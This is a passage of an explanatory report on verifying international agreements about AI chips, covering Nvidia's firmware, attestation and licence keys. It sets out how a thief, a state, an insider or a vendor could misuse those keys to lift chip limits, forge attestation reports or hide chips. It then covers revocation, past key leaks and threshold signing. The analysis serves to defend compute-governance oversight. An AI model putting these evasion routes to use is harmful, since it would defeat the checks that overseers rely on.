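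Nvidia's new oversight arrangements have also drawn criticism. On 30 November the company said it was creating the post of chief compliance officer, who would report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. The chief security officer and a new vice president for global intelligence and national security would report to Huang. A week earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, Nvidia had said the compliance officer would report to a committee of the board. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters that the role was probably "more ceremonial than substantive".

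Direct access to the chief executive can also give a security chief more influence inside a company. But foreign governments that relied on Nvidia's root certificate and reference values would be relying on the people who guard both, and those people might have to refuse a request from the chief executive. An outside auditor who did not report to the chief executive would be better able to confirm that they had refused.

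## What could happen if a firmware or attestation key were stolen or misused?

In 2022, criminals signed malware with Nvidia's stolen keys to deceive Windows users who thought they were installing something else. The owner of an AI chip, by contrast, may well want falsely signed firmware if it removes a limit. An owner evading a rule would look for such firmware, install it willingly and keep quiet about it, so the signature would only have to pass the chip's own check.

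Cryptocurrency miners also had been trying to get around Nvidia's mining limit ever since the company introduced it, according to Sims in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*. TechRadar's *Nvidia's LHR cards appeared to be hacked again, but it's malware* describes a program that supposedly restored full mining speed by replacing a card's driver and start-up firmware. The program was malware, but anyone who fell for it would have installed it deliberately to remove the limit.

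Researchers found the signed Windows malware quickly in 2022 because copies soon appeared on VirusTotal. The owner of a chip running unapproved firmware has no reason to upload a copy and can ignore or turn off antivirus software, so someone else would have to look for the firmware.

If the person with the key wants to spy on the chips or disable them, the owner is a victim and has a strong reason to report the attack. The attacker must also get the firmware installed without the owner's permission.

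### What each key would allow

Four keys matter most for verification. Three normally belong to the vendor: the firmware key, the root key behind the vendor's attestation certificates, and the key that signs the reference values for approved firmware. The fourth would sign licences under a scheme like Petrie's. The table covers the case where the chip's firmware checks licences.

| Misused key | Limits removed? | False reports accepted? | Unlicensed use? | Chips disabled? |
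|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware key | Yes | Possibly, if the altered firmware can misreport itself | Yes | Yes, if somebody installs firmware that refuses to run |
| Attestation root key | No | Yes, including reports from chips that do not exist | No | No |
| Reference-value signing key | No | Yes, because unapproved firmware can appear on the approved list | No | No |
| Licence key | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the holder destroys every copy or refuses to sign |

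Someone with only the firmware key could remove a limit but might still fail attestation, because altered firmware has a different fingerprint from the approved version. However, Baker and colleagues point out that firmware helps attest to itself, so malicious firmware might hide what it is, although they expect attestation to catch the less sophisticated kinds. A thief who also had the reference-value key could add the altered firmware's fingerprint to the approved list. The verifier would then accept the firmware even though the chip had reported its fingerprint accurately.

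A party with the attestation root key could forge certificates for chips that don't exist. Suppose a country declares 10,000 chips and secretly moves 2,000 of them elsewhere. Forged certificates could let other machines respond in place of the missing chips, which would then escape any rule that relies on monitoring. If the firmware itself limits what the chips can do, the country would also need the firmware key to remove those limits.

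A stolen licence key would be harder to notice by checking firmware, because the chip would still be running the correct firmware. In his 2025 proposal, Petrie warns that a thief could issue unlimited valid licences. To detect this, the verifier would have to compare the licences issued with the licences used. If a regulator has issued 30 licences for a chip, and the chip reports that the last one it used was number 34, somebody else is signing them. Petrie also suggests using different licence keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would expose only one batch.

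Choosing who holds the licence key therefore means deciding who governs the chips. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents through signed computing budgets, calls the custody of this key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". The US think tank CNAS (2024) suggests that the manufacturer or a regulator could renew licences. If the manufacturer did, one break-in might give a thief both the licence key and the firmware key.

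### Who might misuse a key, and how anyone would know

**A criminal thief** would want money and could get it by selling signed firmware, extorting the vendor or threatening to disable customers' chips. Lapsus$ tried to sell its supposed mining workaround for $1 million, and firmware that removed a limit from AI chips could be worth far more. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per H100, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. An owner about to lose the use of those chips could pay a great deal to keep them running.

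Criminals have to advertise or make threats, which exposes them. Each buyer might also leak the firmware, and anyone with a copy could show that it carried a valid signature but matched no official release. Still, a thief who sold to one discreet buyer might leave no public trace.

A state that owns the chips would want to do forbidden work while appearing to comply, so it would have no reason to sell the key or boast about it. Petrie (2025) assumes the main opponent is a secret $1 billion project outside government, and treats a state openly unlocking its chips as the harder case. A state cheating on an agreement would have a government's resources and would also need to keep its work secret.

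For chips it had declared, the state would need to pass attestation as well as remove the limit. The firmware key alone would be enough for hidden chips, because nobody would request attestation reports from them.

The best signs of misuse would come from outside the chips. Baker and colleagues propose power sensors, devices that record traffic between chips, protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Suppose a data centre's chips report being idle every night, but its electricity meter shows the same load at 3 a.m. as at noon. The meter doesn't rely on the vendor's signature, so a stolen key would not change its reading. The verifier could not read a meter at a hidden site, so it would have to rely on informants, intelligence, and records of undeclared chips that had left the factory. Ansari also lists inconsistencies in a chip registry among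 the signs that could expose a state.

**An insider at the vendor** might take a bribe, give in to threats, or disagree with the restrictions. If they had a separate version of the firmware signed, the company's signing records should show it. If they hid a backdoor in an official release, the company would sign the release and publish its fingerprint as usual, so there would be no mismatch and every chip running it would pass attestation.

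Reviewers would then have to find the backdoor in the code, where it might look like an honest mistake. Even if they found it, they might not be able to prove it was deliberate. Unexplained payments or a suspicious colleague could be better evidence than anything in the firmware.

**A vendor acting for its own government** could sign altered firmware without stealing a key. Baker and colleagues raise this problem for any verifier who distrusts a chip's designer, since the designer normally has the authority to sign firmware updates. The problem applies to both the United States and China. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a design for confidential computing on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, describes the same kind of secure boot. If Huawei signed a version without the agreed limit at Beijing's request, its chips would accept it, and Washington could make the same request of Nvidia.

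Attestation might not expose the arrangement either. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that nothing in remote attestation's design stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid reports together. It adds that this would not necessarily let them read data already inside a protected chip, but they could add a fake protected machine to a network, perhaps unnoticed. The vendor would also control its own signing records, so a verifier would depend on staff leaks and on measurements taken outside the chip.

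A government might instead want its vendor to spy on or disable chips in a rival country. China has complained to Nvidia about alleged backdoors in its chips, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors and calls backdoors and kill switches single points of failure. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia's firmware key is also a single point of failure, although the company needs it for ordinary updates.

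Disabling a rival's chips would be obvious immediately, and a vendor could probably do it only once before foreign customers left. Spying would be much harder to notice, so the risk of losing customers is a weaker deterrent against it.

### Blaming a thief

If inspectors find unapproved firmware with a valid signature, the owner can blame a stolen key. For example, inspectors in China might find 5,000 Nvidia chips running signed firmware that lacks the agreed licence check. Chinese officials could say that a contractor had bought the firmware from criminals without telling them, or that an American agency had planted it to discredit China. The signature would be consistent with either explanation, and with deliberate cheating.

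Other evidence could make some of these stories less believable. An attacker might plant firmware on a few chips, but 5,000 chips that ran it for six months on a government project would be hard to explain that way. Inspectors could ask who installed it, what the chips computed and who used the results. An owner with good installation records would be in a stronger position than one who had deleted theirs.

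The agreement could also make it a violation to run unapproved firmware, whoever signed it. Baker and colleagues mention a similar approach to parties that refuse to cooperate with verification. Verifiers can presume that the refusal hides a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and the agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. A strict firmware rule would give owners a good reason to check their own chips. However, it would also reward anyone who planted firmware on a rival's chips, so it would probably need a lesser penalty for a party that found such firmware on its own chips and promptly reported it.

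Someone with the attestation root key might also forge a report that made an innocent party appear guilty, and that party could not easily prove that its chip had never sent the report.

Arms-control specialists have dealt with a version of this problem. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper on work at the US Sandia National Laboratories, considers a host country and a monitor that each presume the other will deceive them. Both, and sometimes a third party, need to trust the data. If the host and the monitor share one secret key, either can create a valid message, so an outsider can't tell which of them wrote it. A key pair avoids this. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key methods for a treaty with many parties and says that all critical monitoring stations should authenticate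 their data.

AI chips complicate this solution because both sides rely on the vendor's certificates to authenticate each chip's key. If the vendor's root key leaks, either side can plausibly claim that the other forged a report.

### Doubt about earlier reports

A theft discovered today could also undermine attestation reports from last year. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the vendor might not know when the theft happened. Lapsus$ announced its theft within days, but a government that planned to use a stolen key would keep the theft secret.

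Suppose 100,000 chips each send one report a day for two years, and then the vendor finds that somebody has copied its attestation root key. The verifier has 73 million reports. If it recorded when it received each one, it can still rely on those from before the theft. But if the theft happened some time after the last audit, 18 months ago, and nobody can date it more precisely than that, about 55 million of the reports are in doubt.

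How many the verifier can rescue depends on which key leaked and what records it kept:

- After the theft of the attestation root key, reports from chips whose public keys the verifier had recorded beforehand would still be good evidence. The root key lets a thief certify new keys, but does not reveal the private keys inside existing chips.
- After the theft of the reference-value key, the verifier could compare the original fingerprints with a clean list from the vendor. If it had saved only "pass" or "fail", it could not repeat the check.
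- After the theft of the firmware key, earlier reports would be doubtful mainly if altered firmware could have misreported itself.

The political damage could be greater than the technical damage. A government that had held back its own AI projects would want to know whether its rival had used the stolen key to get ahead. The vendor could investigate but could not prove that nobody had used a copy. A party that already wanted to leave the agreement could cite the theft as its reason. Even a rumour of a theft might be enough, since the vendor would find that just as hard to disprove.

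This gives a motive to a fifth kind of attacker, someone who wants to wreck an agreement. Publishing the key might be enough to do that, without unlocking any chips, because each side would then have to consider whether the other had been using it.

### Would physical attacks make the key unimportant?

A stolen firmware key might add little to what chip owners can already do, since they have the chips in their own buildings and can attack the hardware directly. The history of chip security gives this objection some support. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated leading companies' security features, and list Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia among the companies whose versions of secure boot have failed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well the H100's confidential computing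 would resist a determined attacker.

The main reply is that an owner can reuse one signed file on every chip of a model, but has to do physical work on each chip separately. Ansari accepts that states have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips. He thinks states pose a more serious threat through the supply chain, where one backdoor can spread across a whole production run. A misused firmware key could have a similarly wide effect, and it would also reach chips that had already left the factory.

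The strength of this reply depends on how long each physical attack takes. Suppose a state wants to unlock 100,000 chips, and a technician works 2,000 hours a year:

| Time per chip | Technician-years for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 |
| 8 hours | 400 |
| 40 hours | 2,000 |

The job would be enormous at 40 hours a chip, even before counting the specialized equipment. If each chip took one hour, 50 technicians could finish in a year, which a government could easily afford. Ansari's argument is therefore much stronger for microscopic work on circuits than for a quick attack that technicians could learn to repeat.

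Even a quick physical attack would have drawbacks that a stolen key avoids. Technicians would have to take servers apart, and would ruin some of the chips. If they ruined 5% of 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, the loss would be $150 million. Dozens of people would know about the project, and any of them might talk. The work could also leave marks that inspectors would recognize. With a stolen key, a few administrators could install the firmware using the same tools they use for ordinary updates, and the chips would look untouched.

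Some attacks other than key theft also scale well. If owners can exploit a flaw in the signature check through software, they can do so on every chip of that design without a key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let an attacker extract secrets and forge attestation reports using only software.

A physical attack on one machine can also affect others. *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* (2022) cites earlier work that extracted the attestation keys of individual AMD processors. A key from one processor was enough to attack others. This would matter most to a verifier who accepted a report from any genuine chip, because one who expected a separate report from each chip on a list would notice that several reports came from the same chip.

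Physical attacks therefore matter most when a cheater needs only a few chips, or when a design has a flaw that owners can exploit cheaply. Baker and colleagues have in mind rules for thousands of chips running for months. At that scale, a working key would spare a cheater most of the labour and much of the risk of discovery.

Hardware that better resists physical attack would make the keys more valuable to thieves. Petrie's newer design has thousands of separate licence checks, and a physical attacker would have to start again on each chip. But a thief with the licence key could satisfy every check on every chip that trusted it.

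## Can a stolen key be replaced on devices already in use?

A vendor can replace a stolen firmware key on chips it has already sold only if it designed them to allow this. A chip's fuses permanently hold the fingerprint of the vendor's public key, so designers who want to change keys later give each chip several fingerprints in separate slots, with a separate fuse to cancel each slot.

### How a chip can be made to reject a key

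Suppose a chip leaves the factory with four slots. The vendor signs its firmware with the first private key and locks the other three away. If a thief copies the first key, the vendor can replace it as follows:

1. The vendor signs a new release with the second key.
2. The owner installs the release and restarts the chip, which accepts it because the second key's fingerprint was in its slot all along.
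3. The new firmware burns the fuse that cancels the first slot.
4. From then on, the chip rejects anything signed with the first key, including the vendor's own older releases.

The vendor has to install the new firmware before burning the fuse that revokes the old key. Otherwise the chip would reject the only firmware it had and could not start. Some boards also keep a backup copy of the firmware in case an update fails, and the vendor has to replace that copy too.

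The vendor must also decide which firmware may burn the fuses. If any signed firmware could cancel any slot, a thief with the first key could cancel the other three, and the vendor would have no clean key left. A safer rule lets firmware cancel only the slots before its own, so a thief with the first key cannot cancel anything.

Some designs instead add a layer of keys, as Intel Boot Guard does when it checks the start-up firmware on many PCs. *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023), by the firmware-security company Binarly, explains that the fuses hold a fingerprint of the computer maker's root public key. The root key signs a small file that identifies a second key, which is used to authenticate the firmware. If only the second key were stolen, the maker could sign a new file identifying a replacement. This would not work if the root key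 were stolen, because the thief could sign such files too.

Nvidia says the external security chip on many H100 boards can revoke keys, but the number of spare keys the chip holds does not seem to be public.

### Why a stolen key may keep working

A chip can run out of key slots. Four slots allow three replacements, so a vendor that changed keys every two years as a precaution would reach the last slot after six years, even without a theft. Spare keys are also useless if a thief takes them all at once, so the vendor needs to store them in separate places.

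Other chips never receive the update, either because they are in isolated data centres or because the distribution system fails. PCs have their own version of secure boot, which uses a list of forbidden software called the dbx. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes a mismatch between two copies of this list. Microsoft added entries in July 2024 to block software that could bypass secure boot, but the copy published by the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard, lacked them. Devices that relied on the Forum's copy remained exposed for about six months, although their owners had not refused any update.

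An owner can also refuse the update. Someone who wants to escape a limit can keep the first slot valid by doing nothing.

### Does revocation prevent permanent vulnerabilities?

Baker and colleagues argue that revocation keeps stolen keys from creating permanent vulnerabilities. This is true if the owner is willing to update and the chip has a spare key slot. The owner installs the new release, the chip cancels the old key, and the vulnerability ends once the update is complete.

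The argument does not hold for unwilling owners, because the chip cancels the stolen key only after its owner installs the new firmware. Even if the vendor stops using that key, publishes a warning and releases a replacement, a chip without the update will keep accepting whatever the thief signs unless someone makes the owner install it.

Attestation would show the verifier which chips still need the update. The verifier would need to be able to tell the chips apart. Otherwise, an owner could update one chip and use it to produce the attestations for ten. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that basic serial numbers are not robust against an opponent, but each H100 already has its own private identity key.

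The report would also have to show that the chip had cancelled the old slot. As with rollback counters, the new firmware version isn't enough evidence, because an owner who blocked the fuse from being burned could return to the thief's firmware after the test. A fuse reading that comes from firmware is also hard to trust, since a chip that still accepts the stolen key may be running firmware that misreports its fuses. In a better design, the chip's read-only start-up code would record the state of the fuses before any replaceable firmware runs.

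If the reading is reliable, the verifier needs it only once per chip, because burning a fuse is permanent. An on-site inspector could also try loading a harmless old release, signed with the cancelled key, onto a sample of chips. Updated chips should reject it.

The other keys used for verification differ in who has to act to replace them. The verifier checks signatures made with the attestation root key and the reference-value key, so it can stop trusting either one itself. The vendor would then have to issue new certificates for existing chips, which it could do if it had kept a record of each chip's public key. In Petrie's design, however, the public key for checking licences is inside the firmware, so replacing a stolen licence key would again require every owner to install an update.

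### Four cases of exposed keys

Four well-known cases show how much depends on who controls the device that checks the signature.

| Case | What was exposed | Could the key be replaced in the field? | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Driver-signing keys of Realtek and JMicron | Yes, with new certificates | About a month after discovery for Realtek, five days for JMicron |
| Microsoft email intrusion, 2023 | One key for signing consumer login tokens | Yes, on Microsoft's own servers | About two weeks after a customer's warning |
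| MSI, 2023 | Boot Guard keys for 116 devices, and other firmware keys | Not the Boot Guard keys | No repair on existing devices |
| PKfail, 2024 | One leaked private key, and 21 other untrusted keys | Yes, by updating each device | Unfinished eight years after the first public warning |

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, reports that it included Windows drivers signed with keys stolen from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese semiconductor companies located close together. The certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July 2010, a month after the first public report of the worm. A day later, researchers identified a driver signed with JMicron's key, and VeriSign revoked that certificate on 22 July.

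Either company could get a new certificate and continue to sign software, because Windows trusts the certificate authority and does not need each company's key in advance. However, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras found that the revocation of the certificate in their data took effect from the date the malware was signed, which also invalidated legitimate programs the company had signed later.

The Microsoft key signed the tokens that show a person has logged in to a consumer account. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used it to forge tokens and read email. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, business and government accounts also accepted the tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted victims at 22 organizations, including the US State Department.

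The State Department noticed the intrusion and warned Microsoft on 16 June 2023. Microsoft replaced the key by the end of the month without asking customers to install anything, because its own servers checked the tokens. But the key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had stopped manually replacing such keys in 2021 after an outage. The Board reported that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft could have made it useless years earlier by replacing it on schedule, even without knowing about the theft.

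**The MSI leak** is the closest of the four to the theft of an AI firmware key. The Money Message extortion group attacked the Taiwanese computer maker in March 2023, demanded $4 million and then began releasing the company's data, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. Matrosov and Pagani report that the files contained four private Boot Guard keys affecting 116 MSI devices and 27 firmware-signing keys affecting 57 products.

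Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, said after the MSI leak that Intel Boot Guard keys were "very hard to revoke or change", according to Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* reported that Intel was still investigating. In conference slides from October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani wrote that the fingerprint of the root key is in the hardware and "cannot be changed".

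Some firmware released in 2025 still used leaked Boot Guard keys. A maker that wants to fix an ordinary bug on an affected device has little choice but to keep using the leaked key, because the device accepts only firmware that traces back to it. The maker's repair and an attacker's forgery therefore pass the same check. The owner can avoid the problem only by replacing the hardware or controlling who can install firmware. Neither measure helps a verifier if the owner wants to install the forgery.

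A PC's platform key controls the lists of permitted and forbidden start-up software. American Megatrends International (AMI), a firmware supplier, put test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST" in its sample code, apparently expecting computer makers to substitute their own, but many did not. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) identified 22 untrusted keys, some in use for years, on almost 850 device models. The affected firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024.

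Somebody, allegedly an employee of an outside firmware developer, posted one of the private keys publicly on GitHub in a file with a four-character password. Binarly dated the leak to 2022, but according to the October 2025 slides, the repository was published in January 2023 and removed in June.

The platform key sits in rewritable memory, so makers can replace it without new hardware. The problem was public in 2016, but the number of affected releases kept rising for a while, fell between 2017 and 2020, and then rose again. TechSpot reports that the flaw received a number in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities only at the end of August 2024, about a month after Binarly's disclosure.

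The disclosure had more effect on new products than the 2016 warning did. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no affected firmware among that year's releases. That finding doesn't show how many owners had repaired their existing computers. Of 13,125 firmware files uploaded to Binarly's checking service, 1,380 (10.5%) contained untrusted keys. People who suspected a problem were probably more likely to upload a file, so the figure is a poor estimate for all PCs.

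Similar failures continued in 2025. Matrosov and Pagani report that a firmware update package for devices made by Clevo, a laptop manufacturer, contained two private Boot Guard keys, stored unencrypted in some of the files. They found the same keys protecting 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices. Google researchers also found that AMD processors had been checking microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions, with an example key from a NIST publication, so an attacker did not need to steal it. AMD had used this key from the first generation of its Zen processors to at least the fourth, and has since released updates.

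When a maker reuses a key, each mistake affects more devices. In 2022, a leak of five Boot Guard keys affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Intel, quoted by Binarly, said some production systems had used example keys from its reference code. Using a separate key for each product line limits the damage but gives the maker more keys to protect. According to the October slides, Lenovo firmware released between 2021 and 2025 contained 178 different platform keys, compared with seven for Acer. An AI chip vendor faces the same choice, which would determine whether a theft exposed one batch of chips or an entire generation.

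### How long revocation takes in practice

There is no known theft of an AI chip's firmware key, so nobody has measured how quickly owners would replace a stolen one. The closest evidence comes from Windows code signing, where researchers have counted stolen certificates and timed their revocation.

Kim, Kwon and Dumitras began with antivirus reports on 1,053,114 malicious files that carried signatures. Many of the signatures were invalid copies from other programs. The researchers found 189 malware samples with correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. They judged that the keys for 72 of those certificates had probably been stolen, mainly because the same certificates had also signed harmless software.

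Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates by the time of the 2017 study. They had revoked 15.3% of the stolen certificates and 80% of those issued to shell companies, though there were only five in the second group. The rates may differ because revoking a stolen certificate can disable a real company's software, while revoking a shell company's certificate harms few honest users.

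Many victims don't know that their certificates have been stolen. The researchers emailed 23 publishers whose certificates appeared to be stolen, and eight replied. Five of those eight had not known that anyone was misusing their certificates. One said that every developer had access to the machines storing its signing keys.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) measured the delay more directly in *The Broken Shield*. They collected 145,582 code-signing certificates and checked the certificate authorities' revocation lists every day from 16 April to 10 September 2017. For certificates that had signed malware, they counted the days between the malware's first appearance and the publication of the revocation. The median was 38 days, but a few cases took years, which raised the average to 171.4 days. The longest took 1,553 days. Industry rules generally gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate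 after they learned of the abuse.

Even these figures probably understate the problem, because the study timed only certificates that authorities did eventually revoke. It also found that some revocations did not work:

- Authorities chose the wrong effective date for 62 certificates, so 402 malware samples signed before those dates remained valid.
- 788 certificates did not tell the computer where to check for a revocation.
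- Authorities added 278 certificates to their lists and later removed them.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how many abused certificates nobody had noticed, with a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one security company finds 100 abused certificates and another finds 80, with 20 on both lists. The first company has found a quarter of the second's list, so it has probably found about a quarter of all such certificates, which implies a total of about 400. From real data, they estimated that even a large antivirus company saw only about 36.5% of the certificates used to sign malware. The true share could be lower, because security companies exchange data, which makes their lists overlap more than independent lists would.

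*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent study, examined 3,216,113 signed malicious files collected up to late 2024 and cites the Nvidia theft as a notable case. Recognized authorities had issued 11,797 of the certificates used to sign malware, and had revoked 2,072 of them, or 17.56%. The rate in the 2017 study was 24.32%, but that sample was small and selected differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of a decline.

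Zhao and colleagues identified only 284 stolen certificates, because they relied on certificate authorities to publish a reason for each revocation and most do not. The true number is probably much higher. Malware signed with these stolen keys appeared on VirusTotal an average of 66 days after its signature date, compared with 25 days for malware signed with certificates its makers had obtained in a real company's name. After the thefts, 78% of the stolen certificates were also still used to sign harmless software, which helped to hide the abuse.

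The study also found 3,789 "ghost certificates", which authorities can no longer revoke. Windows expects an authority's revocation list to be signed by the certificate that issued the abused one. Some rules require the authority to destroy the issuing certificate's private key when that certificate expires. Nobody can then sign a list that Windows will accept, so timestamped malware can pass the check indefinitely. One major authority confirmed to the researchers that this had prevented it from revoking a certificate they had reported.

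An AI chip vendor would avoid some of these problems. It signs its own firmware and knows which products trust each key, so it does not need an outside authority to investigate. But a verifier would have no comparable supply of forged firmware samples, because owners evading a rule would not share them.

### What 2% of chips could do without the update

Suppose an agreement covers 100,000 H100-class chips, and a thief sells the key used to sign their firmware. The vendor releases an update that cancels the key, but 2,000 of the chips never install it.

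The H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in AI training, but real training runs achieve only part of that. At an assumed effective speed of 3.5 × 10^14, the 2,000 chips together perform 7 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 5.4 × 10^24 over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). That is roughly half of 10^25, the amount of training computation above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk.

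The time needed to reach the threshold depends on how many chips miss the update:

| Share that never updates | Chips | Days to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 331 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 165 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 66 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 33 |

This assumes that one owner controls all the chips and can connect them well enough to train a single model. If 200 owners had 10 chips each, the chips would be much less useful for a large training run. The same percentage of a larger stock would be more dangerous, however. Two per cent of the roughly 3.6 million H100s and H200s shipped by the end of 2024 is 72,000 chips, which could reach the threshold in under five days if somebody brought them together.

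The period before the update matters more than the chips that never get it. Until the vendor cancels the key, all 100,000 chips would accept the thief's firmware, and together they could perform 10^25 operations in 3.3 days. If it took 38 days to discover the theft and update the chips, the median delay in the 2018 study, they could perform more than 11 times as many. An agreement might therefore require owners to stop large training runs as soon as the vendor reported a theft, and to resume only on chips confirmed to have the update.

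After the deadline, the verifier would have a list of 2,000 chips that had not proved they were updated. Some might be broken or in storage. At eight chips per server, they would fill 250 servers, few enough for inspectors to visit and either update or disconnect. The list would include only declared chips.

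## How could verification depend less on one vendor's keys?

Replacing a stolen key limits the damage from a theft, but the vendor holds the new key too. The parties to an agreement could rely less on that one company by making it guard its keys better, by sharing or transferring the power to sign, or by collecting evidence that does not come from the chip's firmware. Guarding keys better requires the least change and works for every chip already sold, while some of the other options need new chips.

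### Better custody by the vendor

The way a vendor stores its key makes no difference to the signature, so a vendor can improve its custody without updating any chips.

A hardware security module stores a private key and signs files with it without ever releasing the key. Petrie recommends keeping the keys that would sign licences in such modules, behind strict physical access controls, and the modules would suit firmware keys equally well. An intruder could not then copy the key, but could still misuse an employee's account to get malicious firmware signed.

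The modules have weaknesses too. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for this kind of hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but somebody had broken an older IBM model, and it was unclear how well the current ones would withstand an attack by a state. A specialist told Baker and colleagues that researchers had defeated every such module they obtained. However, researchers can buy a module and take their time studying it, while a thief would first have to reach the vendor's own.

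An outside auditor could vouch more easily for how the vendor stores its firmware keys today than for how it stored them in the past. An auditor who watches the vendor generate a key inside a module can testify that no copy left the module, but the keys that existing chips trust have already been generated. Rival governments would probably each want to name an auditor, and the vendor might resist because every visitor learns something about its defences.

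A public log could expose releases that the vendor's managers approved but did not announce. The vendor would publish the fingerprint of every release it signed in a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly edit. To make edits visible, the log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one number represents the whole list. Anyone who saved an earlier number can ask the operator to prove that the new list only adds to the old one. Proving that a particular release is on a list of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes. Browsers such as Chrome already use such logs to catch wrongly issued website certificates.

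The verifier would reject any attestation report whose firmware fingerprint was missing from the log. A thief, or a vendor helping its own government, would have to publish the altered firmware's fingerprint or find a way to make the firmware misreport itself. The two sides could also compare their copies of the log's final number to check whether its operator was showing them different versions.

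A log would not reveal a release the vendor signed but kept secret. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves somebody signed an update, but that proving nobody signed one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device holding the key. Chips already sold start up without checking a log, so hidden chips could run unlisted firmware. Designers could make new chips require proof that a release is in the log, and a thief would then also have to get past the log's operator.

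A fingerprint in a log identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. With a reproducible build, the vendor gives outsiders the source code and the exact tools it used, and they compile the code themselves. If their file matches the signed release bit for bit, they know the release came from the code they read. Compilers often insert dates or folder names that differ between computers, so the vendor has to remove these first.

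Nvidia's GPU firmware is closed, so for outsiders to check it, the company would have to publish it or let reviewers read it confidentially. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm chip companies less than they fear, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs. Nvidia also encrypts some firmware, so reviewers would need to examine the unencrypted version and then confirm that the encrypted file contained the same code.

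Reviewers could also be using compromised tools. A compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code, and everyone who uses that compiler will get the same file, so comparing their files won't reveal it. Somebody also has to read the source code, which is easier when there is less of it. Baker and colleagues contrast Linux, which has millions of lines of code and in which over 1,000 security vulnerabilities were found in recent years, with open-source hypervisors (programs that keep virtual machines apart) of only tens of thousands of lines.

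### Sharing the power to sign

Threshold signing splits a private key so that a set number of holders must cooperate to make one signature. Take the toy RSA key whose private half is 43 and whose public half is the pair 85 and 3, and suppose that the vendor wants to sign a file with the fingerprint 44:

1. The vendor splits 43 into 20 and 23, gives one part to each of two holders, and destroys the original.
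2. The first holder raises 44 to the 20th power, divides by 85 and sends the remainder, 21.
3. The second holder does the same with the 23rd power and sends 39.
4. Anyone can now multiply 21 by 39 to get 819, and divide by 85. The remainder is 54.

Multiplying the two powers adds their exponents, 20 and 23, so the result is the same signature the vendor would have made alone with the whole key. The chip accepts the file, and the holders never had to show each other their parts of the key.

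Requiring any three of five holders to sign takes more bookkeeping. Five people can form ten different groups of three, so the vendor could split the key into three random parts separately for each group. Each holder would keep six parts, one for each group they belong to. Any three holders could sign, but any two would lack a part. Practical schemes achieve the same result with less to store.

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs check an RSA signature at one stage of start-up, so if Nvidia split the matching private key into shares, chips already sold could probably accept signatures made with those shares without any update.

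Petrie and Aarne describe a different method, in which the device counts separate signatures. Their sample code computes the firmware's fingerprint and checks each signature that came with it. It skips any signer who is not on the approved list or whose signature it has already counted, and accepts the firmware once it has enough valid signatures. This leaves a record of who approved each release, and an update can replace one signer without changing the others' keys. But a chip designed to check one signature at start-up can't do this, so the method suits new hardware.

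Threshold signing is weaker for chips already sold, because the vendor once held the whole key. It can destroy the key in front of witnesses, but it can't prove that it kept no copy. If the vendor generated the key in a security module that never releases keys, a hidden copy is less likely, but the vendor can't take the key out to split it. It could instead set the module to sign only when several outsiders approve, though they would be relying on the module's settings and on whoever can change them. For new chips, the holders could generate their parts together, so that the whole key never exists in one place, and the factory could burn the fingerprint of the resulting public key into the fuses.

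### How much safety the holders add

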